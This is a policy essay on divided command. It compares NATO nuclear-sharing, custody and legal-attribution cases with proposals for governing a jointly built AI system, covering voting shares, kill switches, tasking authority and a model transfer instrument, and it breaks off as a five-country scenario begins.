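In 2023, Volkel air base in the Netherlands held an estimated 10 to 15 American nuclear bombs in vaults under its aircraft shelters. Dutch pilots would drop them in a war. Belgium, Germany and Italy have similar arrangements, and Turkey stores American bombs but has no aircraft assigned to carry them. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, estimate that the five countries hold about 100 bombs on six bases.

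The bombs remain American. An American unit on the base maintains them and keeps custody, and the United States keeps the codes that arm them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The most recent public description of how a Dutch pilot would receive one is in the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996). A senior NATO commander gives the Dutch squadron authority for the mission, and American commanders separately give the American unit authority to transfer and release the bomb. The unit hands it over only when valid orders have come through both chains of command.

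Those orders need political approval. According to a 2020 NATO factsheet, the Nuclear Planning Group is the alliance's senior body on nuclear matters, but the Council remains the ultimate authority. Every member except France attends the group. NATO stated in 2022 that a nuclear mission requires explicit approval from the group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The Dutch government would also have to let its pilots take off.

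So many governments could refuse on paper, but only a few could physically prevent anything. If the United States withholds the codes, the Dutch squadron can't use the bomb as a nuclear weapon. If the Netherlands keeps its fighters on the ground, no Dutch aircraft will drop the bomb, but the United States has its own bombers and submarines. If Luxembourg refused in the Nuclear Planning Group, it would deny the mission NATO's approval, but it has no physical control over the bombs and could not stop an American president who decided to act outside NATO.

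The separate routes also offer less protection than they seem to, because SACEUR, the NATO commander most likely to send the mission order, also holds an American post. One general may therefore be in both chains of command. The arrangement protects the United States very well against an ally that wants to use a bomb on its own, but the allies' main protection is that their pilots and runways can't be used without their consent.

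Hosts have some physical power of this second kind. Turkey does not let the United States permanently base the bombers that would carry the bombs stored at Incirlik. In a crisis the United States would have to fly aircraft in to collect the bombs or move the bombs elsewhere, and a Turkish government that objected could make either very difficult.

### Custody before there were locks

The United States learned from experience that legal custody of its warheads in Europe was not enough. NATO agreed in December 1957 that the warheads would stay under American control, separate from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, until the United States released them. At least one American custodian was supposed to be with the weapons at all times.

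In 1960 members of a joint committee of Congress inspected the controls and found that they often existed more in theory than in practice. Some allies kept aircraft on alert with American weapons ready for use, and could have launched them on their own. The custodian was there, but he could hardly have stopped a whole squadron from taking off.

President Kennedy temporarily halted new deployments to the allies, and from 1962 the United States fitted weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without the right code. Modern versions use codes of 6 or 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. An ally that seized a bomb from its custodian would still need the code to arm it.

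Even a lock depends on the people who manage it. Kristensen and colleagues repeat an account by Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, that the unlock code for missiles in US silos was eight zeros until 1977. The account is poor evidence about the bombs in Europe, because it concerns different weapons and the US Air Force has disputed it. But the failure it describes is plausible, since officers who worry about being unable to fire in time have a reason to make the code easy.

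A lock can also protect both sides. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles under a "dual key" system. A British officer had the key that launched the missile, and an American officer had the key that armed the warhead. Neither country could use the missile alone, even if its government decided it had the right to. But either country could also make the missile useless in a war by withholding its key, which is one reason Britain also wanted nuclear weapons of its own.

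Partners in a joint AI project could agree in writing that none of them may run the system without the others' consent. But a partner with a complete copy of the weights and enough chips could run it anyway, which would put it in the same position as the allies Congress visited in 1960.

### "Supreme national interests"

Britain's nuclear submarines have the opposite arrangement. They serve NATO, but neither NATO nor the United States has a key.

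In December 1962 Kennedy met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in Nassau in the Bahamas. Kennedy had just cancelled Skybolt, an American missile Britain was relying on to keep its bombers useful. He offered Polaris missiles instead, which Britain would put in its own submarines with its own warheads. In return Britain would assign the submarines to NATO for the alliance's defence and target them according to NATO's plans. Macmillan accepted, with the exception that Britain could use the submarines on its own account if it judged that its "supreme national interests" required it. The wording is in the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*.

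The statement does not define those interests, and Britain alone judges whether they are at stake. A month later a member of parliament asked the defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, how far the submarines would be subject to an American veto. Thorneycroft replied that Britain had "an absolute right" to use its weapons for any purpose under the exception (Hansard (1963)).

The chain of command is consistent with his answer. Denis Healey, a later defence secretary, assured his prime minister in 1967 that Britain would keep control of the firing chain and that no submarine commander could fire without the prime minister's specific authority. Under the procedure worked out in the 1960s, SACEUR would consult the American president and send a request to a British admiral who also held a NATO post. The admiral would consult the prime minister before passing anything to a submarine. NATO has since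 abolished the Atlantic command that included this post, but Davis (2015), in *The British Bomb and NATO*, found that the essentials of the procedure had survived. The prime minister can block a launch that SACEUR requests and can also order one independently.

Assignment to NATO is therefore the default, but Britain can depart from it whenever it thinks the matter grave enough. No one knows how this exception would work in a crisis, because Britain has never invoked it to fire a weapon. Davis doubts that Britain would launch if America opposed it, and reports a continuing dispute over whether Britain could launch without American targeting information. The British defence ministry insisted in 2006 that the system was fully independent.

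Both may be right, but about different periods. Britain draws its current missiles, called Trident, from a stock it shares with the US Navy, and American facilities service them. The United States probably could not stop a British submarine from firing tomorrow. But it could end its support, and over some years Britain would run short of missiles it trusted. A partner that took its own copy of a jointly built AI might face the same decline if the others kept the chips and the people needed to update it.

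### Maven at NATO headquarters

NATO already uses an AI system that belongs to the alliance's commanders rather than to one member's forces. On 25 March 2025 its communications agency completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American software company, for Allied Command Operations, the command that SACEUR heads (NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025)). Maven combines military data from many sources and uses AI, including large language models, to help staff follow a battle, make plans and find targets. By August 2025 NATO had deployed it across that command (the Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025)). Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", and urged care with the data going in and out.

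NATO does not appear to have published rules on who may task Maven. SACEUR's command uses it, so the command's staff presumably task it as they would any other part of a headquarters, without asking member governments each time. Members still decide which national data to share, and they can refuse to let their own forces attack a target that Maven helped to find. In 1999 a French official could study the aiming point on a Belgrade bridge before anyone bombed it. If software helps a headquarters propose targets much faster, governments will have to review them faster too, or approve them by category.

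Members disagree about who could stop the system. In October 2026 Ukraine accused the United States of slowing Starshield, a military satellite service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk said the American military decided on any limits, and President Trump said he had not slowed the service. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) reports that Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, then told Reuters that neither his company nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven.

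Mosley was speaking for the seller, and his assurance covers only an off switch. A supplier can also withhold updates, repairs or skilled staff, and unmaintained software becomes less useful and less secure. NATO would have more time to react than after a sudden shutdown, but it would still need another supplier.

European governments have drawn different conclusions. The German armed forces are doing without the software, according to *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026), and France has built its own system, Arcadia. In mid-November, *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reported that several defence ministries were looking for ways to depend less on the company. Two weeks later Poland signed a national contract for Maven, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making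 with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). The contract gives Poland a system it can assign work to without going through SACEUR, but Poland still depends on the same American supplier.

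## Who answers in law when command is divided?

Suppose the Dutch brigade does shell the town across the river, on the NATO general's orders, and kills a family in their cellar. The general chose the target, Dutch soldiers fired the guns, and the Netherlands had full command of the brigade throughout. A surviving relative who wants compensation has to work out which of them is legally responsible and then find a court that can hear the claim.

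Lawyers use the term "attribution" for the question of whether the shelling was the Netherlands' act, NATO's, or both. Finding a court to hear the case can be even harder than settling that question. International organisations are often immune from suit in national courts, and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints only against parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which neither NATO nor the UN has joined.

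### Two tests of responsibility

The *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011), from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set a test for troops that a state puts at an organisation's disposal. Under Article 7, their conduct is the organisation's act if the organisation has effective control over that conduct. A document giving NATO operational command therefore does not settle the matter, and a court has to find out who actually controlled the particular shelling, arrest or expulsion.

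Article 7 applies to troops that a state has lent without handing them over completely. Peacekeepers are the standard example, because their governments keep the power to discipline and prosecute them. If a state fully seconds someone to an organisation, that person's conduct is attributed only to the organisation.

*The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations* records that the UN General Assembly only took note of the articles in December 2011. They are not a treaty, but courts have used Article 7 as a statement of existing law.

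The European Court of Human Rights applied a rival test in *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007). The judges asked which body had kept "ultimate authority and control", even if it had delegated operational command. They meant the UN Security Council's authority over a mission, not the full command that nations keep over their soldiers.

### Kosovo: a cluster bomb and a detention

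On 11 March 2000, eight boys playing in the hills near Mitrovica, in northern Kosovo, found unexploded cluster bombs that NATO had dropped the year before. One of the boys threw a bomb into the air and it exploded, killing Gadaf Behrami and blinding his brother. France led the NATO brigade in that sector, and a French officer accepted that the peacekeeping force had known about the bombs for months but had not given them high priority. The force marked out the site the day after the explosion.

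The boys' father complained to a claims office in Kosovo, which passed the complaint to the French. The French rejected it, partly because mine clearance had been the UN's responsibility since July 1999. The UN later told the Strasbourg court that it had left the site uncleared because NATO's force had not told it where the bombs were.

Ruzhdi Saramati complained about an order from the NATO force's commander, a Norwegian who considered him a security threat. UN police arrested him on that order in July 2001. A French general took over the command in October. Saramati spent about six months in detention on the force's authority alone, until a court convicted him of attempted murder. Kosovo's Supreme Court later quashed the conviction.

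The Behrami family brought their case against France, and Saramati brought his against France and Norway. The judges found that the UN's civil administration in Kosovo was responsible for supervising mine clearance. Because that administration was part of the UN, they attributed the failure to clear the bombs to the UN.

Detention was the NATO force's job, and the judges applied the new test to it. The Security Council had expressly authorised the force in advance, limited its mandate and required it to report back. The judges therefore concluded that the Council had kept ultimate authority and delegated only operational command, so the detention was also attributable to the UN. A majority declared both complaints inadmissible because the court has no power over the UN.

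The judges knew that nations had kept full command of their troops. The applicants' lawyers called it disingenuous to accept that each nation had exclusive control of its soldiers but deny that it had jurisdiction. The judges answered that NATO's command had to be effective but did not have to be exclusive. They saw no sign that any contributing nation had interfered in Saramati's detention.

### Nobody left to sue

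Critics of the 2007 test object that it lets everyone escape legal responsibility. The contributing states are not responsible because the commander acts for the UN, and the UN cannot be a defendant before the European Court of Human Rights. The force's members were also immune from Kosovo's courts.

The Security Council's authority was remote, too. The negotiators of an agreement on Russian troops in Kosovo described the link between the Security Council and NATO's Council as "Consultation/Interaction", so the UN body could hardly have ordered a soldier to release Saramati. The mission was also to continue until the Security Council decided otherwise, which meant that one permanent member could keep it going by veto. The judges noticed this but did not think it enough to change the result. The International Law Commission later commented that operational control seems more significant than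 ultimate control, since ultimate control hardly implies a role in the act.

The critics are right about the test, but a better one might not have helped Saramati. NATO's commander ordered the detention, and nobody showed that Norway or France was involved. A court applying an effective control test would probably have held NATO responsible, and NATO, like the UN, is not a party to the Convention.

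The Behrami family had a better case against France. In August 1999 the force's headquarters told its brigades to mark the edges of known bomb sites, aiming to finish by 10 October. Five months later, the site where the boys were playing was still unmarked. If the judges had asked who controlled that particular failure, they would have had to look closely at the French-led brigade.

### Iraq: a British detention centre

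Britain tried to use the decision within months. Hilal Al-Jedda, a dual British and Iraqi national, had been in a British-run detention centre in Basra since October 2004. The British authorities believed he was helping to smuggle detonation equipment and an explosives expert into Iraq. They held him for more than three years without charge.

In the lower courts, the British government accepted that Hilal Al-Jedda, whom British troops were holding in Iraq, was within its jurisdiction. After the European Court of Human Rights' 2007 decision on Kosovo, the government told the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that his detention was the UN's act because the Security Council had authorised the American-led Multinational Force in which the troops served.

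Four of the five judges disagreed. Lord Bingham wrote that the analogy with Kosovo broke down "at almost every point". The UN had not sent the coalition to Iraq, the coalition had never disclaimed responsibility for its troops, and the UN had never accepted that responsibility. Lord Brown found the precise meaning of ultimate authority and control "somewhat elusive". Al-Jedda still lost, because the judges held that the Security Council's resolution took priority over his right to liberty.

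He won in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom* (2011). The judges found that Britain had violated his right to liberty, and awarded him damages. According to a summary by the Nuhanovic Foundation, a Dutch organisation concerned with reparations for war victims, they concluded that the UN had neither effective control nor ultimate authority. The coalition had been in charge before the UN gave it a mandate and stayed in charge afterwards, and UN bodies had repeatedly expressed concern about how many people it was interning. Since the UN met neither test, the judges did not have to choose between them.

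Lord Rodger's dissent in London poses a problem for the 2007 test. He pointed out that in Iraq, as in Kosovo, the Security Council had given the force a mandate before the arrest in question, and he saw no relevant legal difference between the two. If an express mandate and regular reports gave the UN ultimate control of the force in Kosovo, it is hard to explain why they did not do so in Iraq. The effective control test explains the Iraqi result more easily, since British soldiers ran the detention centre and held Al-Jedda there.

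### Srebrenica: two responsible parties

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in Bosnia that the UN had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. Thousands of people had fled to the compound of the UN peacekeepers there, a Dutch battalion known as Dutchbat. On 13 July Dutch soldiers made some of them leave, including an electrician named Rizo Mustafić and the father and brother of Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter. The Bosnian Serb forces killed all three.

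The families could not sue the UN. In *the State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*, an advisory opinion for the Dutch Supreme Court, Vlas (2013) notes that the court had upheld the UN's immunity the year before, in a case that other survivors had brought. The families sued the Netherlands instead, and the state argued that Dutchbat had been under UN command.

In *Hasan Nuhanovic against the State of the Netherlands* (2011), the Court of Appeal in The Hague applied the test of effective control and accepted that more than one party could have it. The court considered who had ordered the conduct and, if nobody had, who had the power to prevent it. After Srebrenica fell, the Dutch government had taken part in decisions about the evacuation, and it could have stopped Dutchbat, the Dutch UN battalion, from sending the men away. In *Dual Attribution*, Nollkaemper noted that the ruling departed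 from earlier case law.

The Supreme Court upheld the result on 6 September 2013. According to *Supreme Court Decision Rendered in Dutchbat Case* (2013), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the judges held that Article 7 applied because the Netherlands had transferred command and control to the UN but kept disciplinary powers and criminal jurisdiction. International law allowed them to attribute the same act to both a state and an organisation (dual attribution), so they could hold the Netherlands responsible without deciding whether the UN also had effective control.

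The state had also asked the courts to show restraint in judging a peace mission. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2013) refused, but said that judges must allow for decisions soldiers make under great pressure in war. Amnesty International's *Netherlands Supreme Court hands down historic judgment over Srebrenica genocide* (2013) said the ruling was the first to hold an individual government responsible for its peacekeepers' conduct under a UN mandate.

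Relatives of other victims brought a second case, which ended in 2019, and Dutch courts took a narrower view of the state's responsibility. They held it responsible only for what Dutchbat did after the late evening of 11 July, by which time the Dutch government had become involved in the evacuation. Before that evening, the Netherlands also had full command of the battalion, but not effective control.

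Dual attribution removes the main injustice of the 2007 decision, because a victim can sue whichever responsible party a court can reach. It may be hard on that party, which could have to pay for a joint failure while its partner is immune.

### Kunduz: what the judges left open

The clearest chance to rule on full command came from Afghanistan. On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers. Later that day the tankers got stuck on a sandbank seven kilometres from a German-led base near Kunduz. That night the German colonel commanding the base asked for aircraft. NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan would send them only if its troops were in contact with the enemy, so he declared that they were, although they were not.

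Two American fighter jets arrived, and the pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people around them. The colonel refused and ordered them to bomb, relying on an informant who said that only insurgents were present. In fact, many villagers were there collecting fuel. Nobody has established how many people died, but Germany paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 dead and to 11 of the injured, without accepting legal liability.

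The colonel was in two chains of command, both of which ran through the same German brigadier-general. For operations he answered to NATO's headquarters, which had operational control. For discipline and administration he answered to the defence ministry in Berlin.

Abdul Hanan lost two sons, aged 12 and 8, in the bombing. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the German investigation, not the bombing. In *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), his lawyers argued that Germany had kept full command and that the colonel had given his orders without consulting any superior. Germany replied that keeping full command made no difference, because nations had also kept full command in Kosovo. Five other governments supported Germany.

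The judges did not decide between them on full command. They found that Germany had a duty to investigate for two reasons. It had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its soldiers, which barred Afghanistan from prosecuting them, and German and international law required it to look into a possible war crime. They added that this did not make the strike itself attributable to Germany. The European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021), reports that the court then held unanimously that the investigation had been good enough.

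*European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), a statement by ECCHR, a Berlin human rights organisation whose founder represented Hanan, welcomed the duty to investigate but expressed disappointment at the outcome. German courts had already refused Hanan compensation. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice left open whether anyone could sue Germany over an operation under NATO's operational command, but held that German law on state liability does not cover harm to foreigners in an armed conflict abroad. It also found that the colonel had not culpably broken the laws of war.

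### Would liability keep governments at home?

In all three Strasbourg cases, governments warned that liability would make them less willing to lend troops. Poland said in the Kosovo case that liability would have a "devastating effect" on peacekeeping. On this view, a government that hands over the direction of its soldiers should not be liable for orders it did not give. The Kosovo applicants replied that fear of discouraging governments could not justify denying people their rights under the Convention.

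The argument had some effect in *Hanan*. The judges refused to hold that opening an investigation is enough by itself to bring a death abroad within the court's jurisdiction, partly because governments might then stop investigating.

Little evidence supports the warning as a prediction. By 2004 a British court had accepted that it could hear a claim about British soldiers in Kosovo, and Britain later sent thousands of troops to Afghanistan. The Netherlands joined a UN mission in Mali the year after it lost the Srebrenica case. But two countries do not prove much, and a government may decline a mission because of liability without saying so.

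The fairness argument is stronger, but it does not support the 2007 test. The effective control test already protects a government that had no part in an order and could not have stopped it. The governments' argument works best against a rule that would make a nation liable for everything its troops do simply because it kept full command, and nobody has adopted that rule.

### Answering at home

Governments keep full command so that they can protect their soldiers, discipline them under national rules, and respond when voters and parliaments object to how others are using them. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, gave these reasons in an opinion that the European Court of Human Rights quoted in 2007. Most of the reasons governments have for keeping full command have little to do with foreign victims. A NATO commander gives orders to the national commander,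 who carries them out on his own country's authority.

American policy is the strictest version of this. Under a directive on peace operations that President Bill Clinton signed in May 1994, the president never gives up command of American forces, though he may place them under a foreign officer's operational control. This is because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and both an American officer's right to give orders and the duty to obey them come from him. A foreign general is outside that chain of command, so Americans follow his orders only because their own commanders have told them to.

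The directive also had a political purpose. Seven months earlier, 18 American soldiers had died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia. Many in Congress blamed the UN, although the raid had been under American command. Clinton's promise that command would stay with the president let him tell Congress that an American would always be answerable.

Retained command can also protect a president from restrictions by Congress. When members of the House proposed limits in 1996 on placing American troops under UN control, Justice Department lawyers advised that the choice of commander belonged to the president. Retained command does little for foreign victims, because American law bars most claims for damages that arise from combat or events abroad.

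Parliaments have sometimes gone further than courts. A Bundestag inquiry into the Kunduz strike, set up in December 2009, reported in 2011 that the colonel had partly violated NATO's rules of engagement and should not have ordered the bombing, though it found his decision understandable. By then the defence minister at the time of the strike had left the government, and Germany's top general had lost his post. In the Netherlands, the whole cabinet resigned over Srebrenica in April 2002, eleven years before the Supreme Court found the state liable.

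A parliament can hold its own ministers and officers to account, but not an ally's general. The Bundestag could question the colonel at Kunduz because he was German. If an American officer had ordered the strike and a German pilot had dropped the bombs, the Bundestag could have asked why Germany had lent the pilot and why nobody had stopped him, but it could not have made the American explain himself. The rulings on AWACS crews established the Bundestag's right to vote on deployments, which lets it deal with part of this problem before troops are sent.

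### Does full command bring liability?

No court in these cases held a state responsible merely because it had kept full command. The specific powers within full command mattered more. Germany had a duty to investigate because it had kept criminal jurisdiction. The Netherlands had kept both criminal jurisdiction and disciplinary powers, so Article 7 still applied to it, and its responsibility depended on the facts.

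Of the powers a government keeps over its troops, the power to prevent an act comes closest to making it liable. The British government used that power when it refused to let British vehicles block the runways at Pristina. If a government learns of a plainly unlawful order in time, has an officer on the spot who can refuse it, and does nothing, a court that followed the 2011 Hague ruling could hold it responsible alongside NATO. Partners who kept the right to shut down a joint AI project might face the same argument if they knew of a harmful task and let it run.

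Such a rule could discourage governments from reviewing targets, because a defence ministry that learns of a bad order may have to answer for allowing it, while one that never asks can plead ignorance. Courts could reduce this incentive by asking what a government should have known, but the judges in these four cases did not have to decide that.

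## What would the same division look like for a jointly built AI?

Researchers have published several plans for states to build an advanced AI together. These plans borrow mostly from the European physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus, and Intelsat, which once ran the world's communications satellites. None is modelled on NATO's command arrangements, so the comparison here between degrees of military command and powers over an AI is new, and no project has put it into practice.

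The plans cover voting in some detail, but most of them leave open who could give the finished system work.

### One laboratory for the whole world

The oldest and most sweeping plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposed a single, highly secure facility that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Every member state would ban training runs above a set size anywhere else. The consortium's eventual aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

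Under the plan, all member states would share the benefits, but not all would see the internal research. The consortium would vet its findings before sharing them with other researchers, even those from member countries. The plan suggests starting with narrow scientific work such as medicine, but it has no voting rule and does not settle who would choose the system's tasks.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with the opposite purpose, to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability. The members of its council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree on every "proactive" decision. Consensus may suit a body that mainly keeps limits in place, but a project that runs an AI has to make many more decisions, some of them overnight.

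### Votes in proportion to money

The research organisation Forethought has done the most detailed work on voting. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the satellites. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed to keep at least 50.5 per cent.

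On fourteen kinds of important decision, the Americans also needed 12.5 per cent of the vote from other members. If the members could not agree within 60 days, that figure fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

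Intelsat had little need for a rule on tasking because members paid for the capacity they used, much as the owners of the C-17s at Pápa use the flying hours they have bought. The armed forces also set up their own satellite systems, which kept some of the most sensitive work off Intelsat. The members of a joint AI project might not be able to move such work to separate systems.

The 2025 study left the voting shares for an AI project open. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, proposes some. The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and votes. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would have 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves,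 and sell the remaining 23 per cent to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The draft treaty attached to the note leaves out the founders' condition. If only the nine founders had shares and the project counted only their votes, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and could take every major decision by itself. It would lose that power only after other countries had acquired more than 11 of the remaining shares, and sales to companies would not count towards the 11. With the founders' condition, it would need the support of five other founders from the first day.

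Major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to place on the principles it is trained to follow, but not which daily tasks to give it. If assigning work is an ordinary decision, the United States can do it with its 52 per cent of the vote, but if every new use counts as a deployment, each one needs a supermajority. It is therefore unclear whether a model that already helps hospitals plan their staffing would need another vote before it starts defending their computers.

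Forethought also proposes two physical safeguards against an American seizure of the system. All the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders. If one founder may use a kill switch alone, New Zealand could turn the AI off, even though it would have perhaps 2 per cent of the votes and almost no say over what the AI does.

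### Plans without the United States

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a "CERN for AI". In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) designed one for the EU and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Political representatives of the member states would sit on its board. A country's votes would depend partly on how much it invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and the founders would negotiate the threshold. The board could suspend a member's voting rights, restrict its access to sensitive technology or, for a serious breach, expel it.

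An executive director would run daily operations, in which the board could not interfere, and report every quarter. This plan comes closer than the others to specifying who would assign the system's tasks. But the institution is a research laboratory whose daily operations are research programmes. If a government wanted the AI to help fight off hackers, that would be both a daily task and a "high-stakes" matter, and the board is supposed to decide high-stakes matters.

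The EU's own plans are more modest. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published the blueprint, hopes the Commission's Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) could become the research hub of such an institution. *The European Commission is playing with words*, published in Science Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers and computing power but not enough of either to compete alone. Member states would oversee the partnership, and appointed leaders would have operational autonomy. The proposal has no voting rule. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally and give members access, or release them to everyone.

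That choice would largely settle who controls how the AI is used. A central operator can refuse a task. If a licensee has the weights, the licence can forbid a task, but the operator has to trust the licensee to obey. Once the project has released the weights openly, it can't refuse anyone.

The US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, which also cut off US allies. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) sketched a response to the shutdown by the EU, Canada and Australia that would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. A company would build the AI, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company. Other countries could buy guaranteed access but not full voting rights. Leicht gives no rule for assigning the system's work.

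Leicht does propose a strict rule on leaving. Members would commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in a form they could not recover if they left, because he expects Washington to tempt them away one at a time. NATO, by contrast, lets a government bring its troops home whenever it likes. Leicht doubts that the project will ever happen.

Governments have so far shown more interest in supervising AI than in building it together. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced systems and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Joint projects exist on a smaller scale. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes OpenGPT-X, in which ten German research centres, universities and companies built language models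 together. Such projects usually divide authority through partnership agreements, and the OpenGPT-X partners split data preparation, training and evaluation among themselves.

### From command over troops to powers over an AI

Full command over a brigade corresponds most closely to custody of an AI's weights. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of collective ownership, explains why. If partners pool their computing power to train a model and one of them then keeps the weights to itself, the project "has redistributed effort without redistributing power". The other degrees of authority follow from there:

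| NATO degree | Powers over a joint AI | What the holder may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Keep the weights; retrain, copy or restrict the system; withdraw it or shut it down for good | No limit |
| Operational command | Assign any task; shift computing power between tasks and users; delegate the lower degrees | Retrain the system, copy the weights or shut it down for good |
| Operational control | Run approved classes of task for a set time | Add new classes of task, alter the system or split it for separate use |
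| Tactical control | Give individual instructions within a task | Choose the task |
| Administrative control | Maintain and secure the system and its data centres | Assign or refuse tasks |

The top row is ultimate authority, and the next three are degrees of tasking authority. NATO separates tactical command from tactical control, but the table doesn't give tactical command its own row because an analyst who breaks a job into parts and types an instruction for each exercises both at once.

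Splitting needs explaining because an AI can run as thousands of copies at once. A director with operational control could run all of them on the approved work, using the project's own chips. The director could not give two hundred of them to a national intelligence agency for its own purposes, just as a NATO commander with operational control may not detach a Dutch battalion.

Retraining is in the top row even though NATO gave SACEUR direct control over the higher training of national forces in 1954. A Belgian division that had trained under SACEUR still had Belgian officers who could telephone Brussels. Retraining an AI, by contrast, can give it abilities, or a preference for one member's interests, that the other members never agreed to.

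The authority to stop the AI is harder to allocate because it includes two different powers. Anyone who may assign a task should also be able to call it off, as a general can call off an attack. The power to shut the system down permanently, or to take it away from the director altogether, belongs to the members.

The jointly owned AWACS fleet is a better comparison for administrative control than a borrowed brigade, because the fleet's headquarters has this power. The engineers who maintain the AI's servers would have no say over its tasks, but they might be able to copy its weights, so the project would have to watch them more closely than an army watches its supply clerks.

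The table also makes control look tidier than it is today. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) examines who controls the most advanced AI models, the computing power they need, the applications built on them and the deployment of those applications, and finds no organisation that controls all four. Control of a joint project could easily be split too, with the weights in one country, most of the chips in another and the operators in a third. Its founding agreement would therefore have to name a holder for each power in the table, because the term "full command" would not specify who can access the system.

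### A model transfer instrument

The members of a joint AI project could give their director authority through a written instrument modelled on a nation's transfer message. The draft below gives the director operational control for one purpose, defence against cyberattacks, and assumes that the members hold ultimate authority together. If one member held that authority alone, that member would grant the transfer.

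1. Purpose. The members transfer operational control of the system to the director, to protect hospitals, power grids and water supplies on their territory from cyberattack.
2. Duration. The transfer lasts 90 days. It then ends, unless the members renew it by the majority that approved it.
3. Permitted tasks. The director may use the system to search for flaws and intruders in networks whose owners have agreed, and to write, test and install repairs. The director may not use it to enter any other computer.
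4. Powers that the members keep. Only the members may retrain the system, copy its weights or give anyone else separate use of it.
5. Caveats. A member may restrict the use of its own staff, data, networks and data centres by written notice. A restriction on the whole system needs the members' approval.
6. Reporting. The director sends every member a daily record of tasks, and reports any breach of these terms within an hour.
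7. Recall. Any member may suspend the transfer once, for up to 72 hours, by giving its reasons in writing. The transfer then ends, unless the members vote to resume it by the majority that approved it. The director may first finish or undo any repair that would otherwise leave a network unsafe.

The purpose has to be narrow, because a broad one such as "protecting the members' security" would cover almost any task, including an attack.

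The 90-day length is arbitrary, but there are good reasons to set a fixed end. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours an explicitly interim arrangement for an entire project, and the 2026 draft treaty would require permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Permission for a class of task should expire much sooner. An expiry date also means that supporters have to win a second vote to extend the permission, which supporters of the open-ended mission in Kosovo do not.

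Quarterly reports, as proposed in the plan for a CERN for AI, would be too slow here. In three months the system could search a very large number of networks, and the whole transfer would be over before the members read about it.

The draft still doesn't say who decides whether a particular task falls within clause 3, and the director will decide unless someone else is given that job. Like the senior national officers in a NATO force, an official from each member could hold up a doubtful task for a few hours while the governments confer.

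### Five members and one request

Suppose Germany, France, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway have built an AI together. Germany paid 34 per cent of the cost, France 28, Canada 20, the Netherlands 12 and Norway 6, and each country's share of the votes equals its share of the cost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that a company building AGI could issue classes of shares with different voting rights, and a joint project could similarly give Norway more than 6 per cent of the votes. The main data centre is in Germany, and a smaller one is in the Netherlands.

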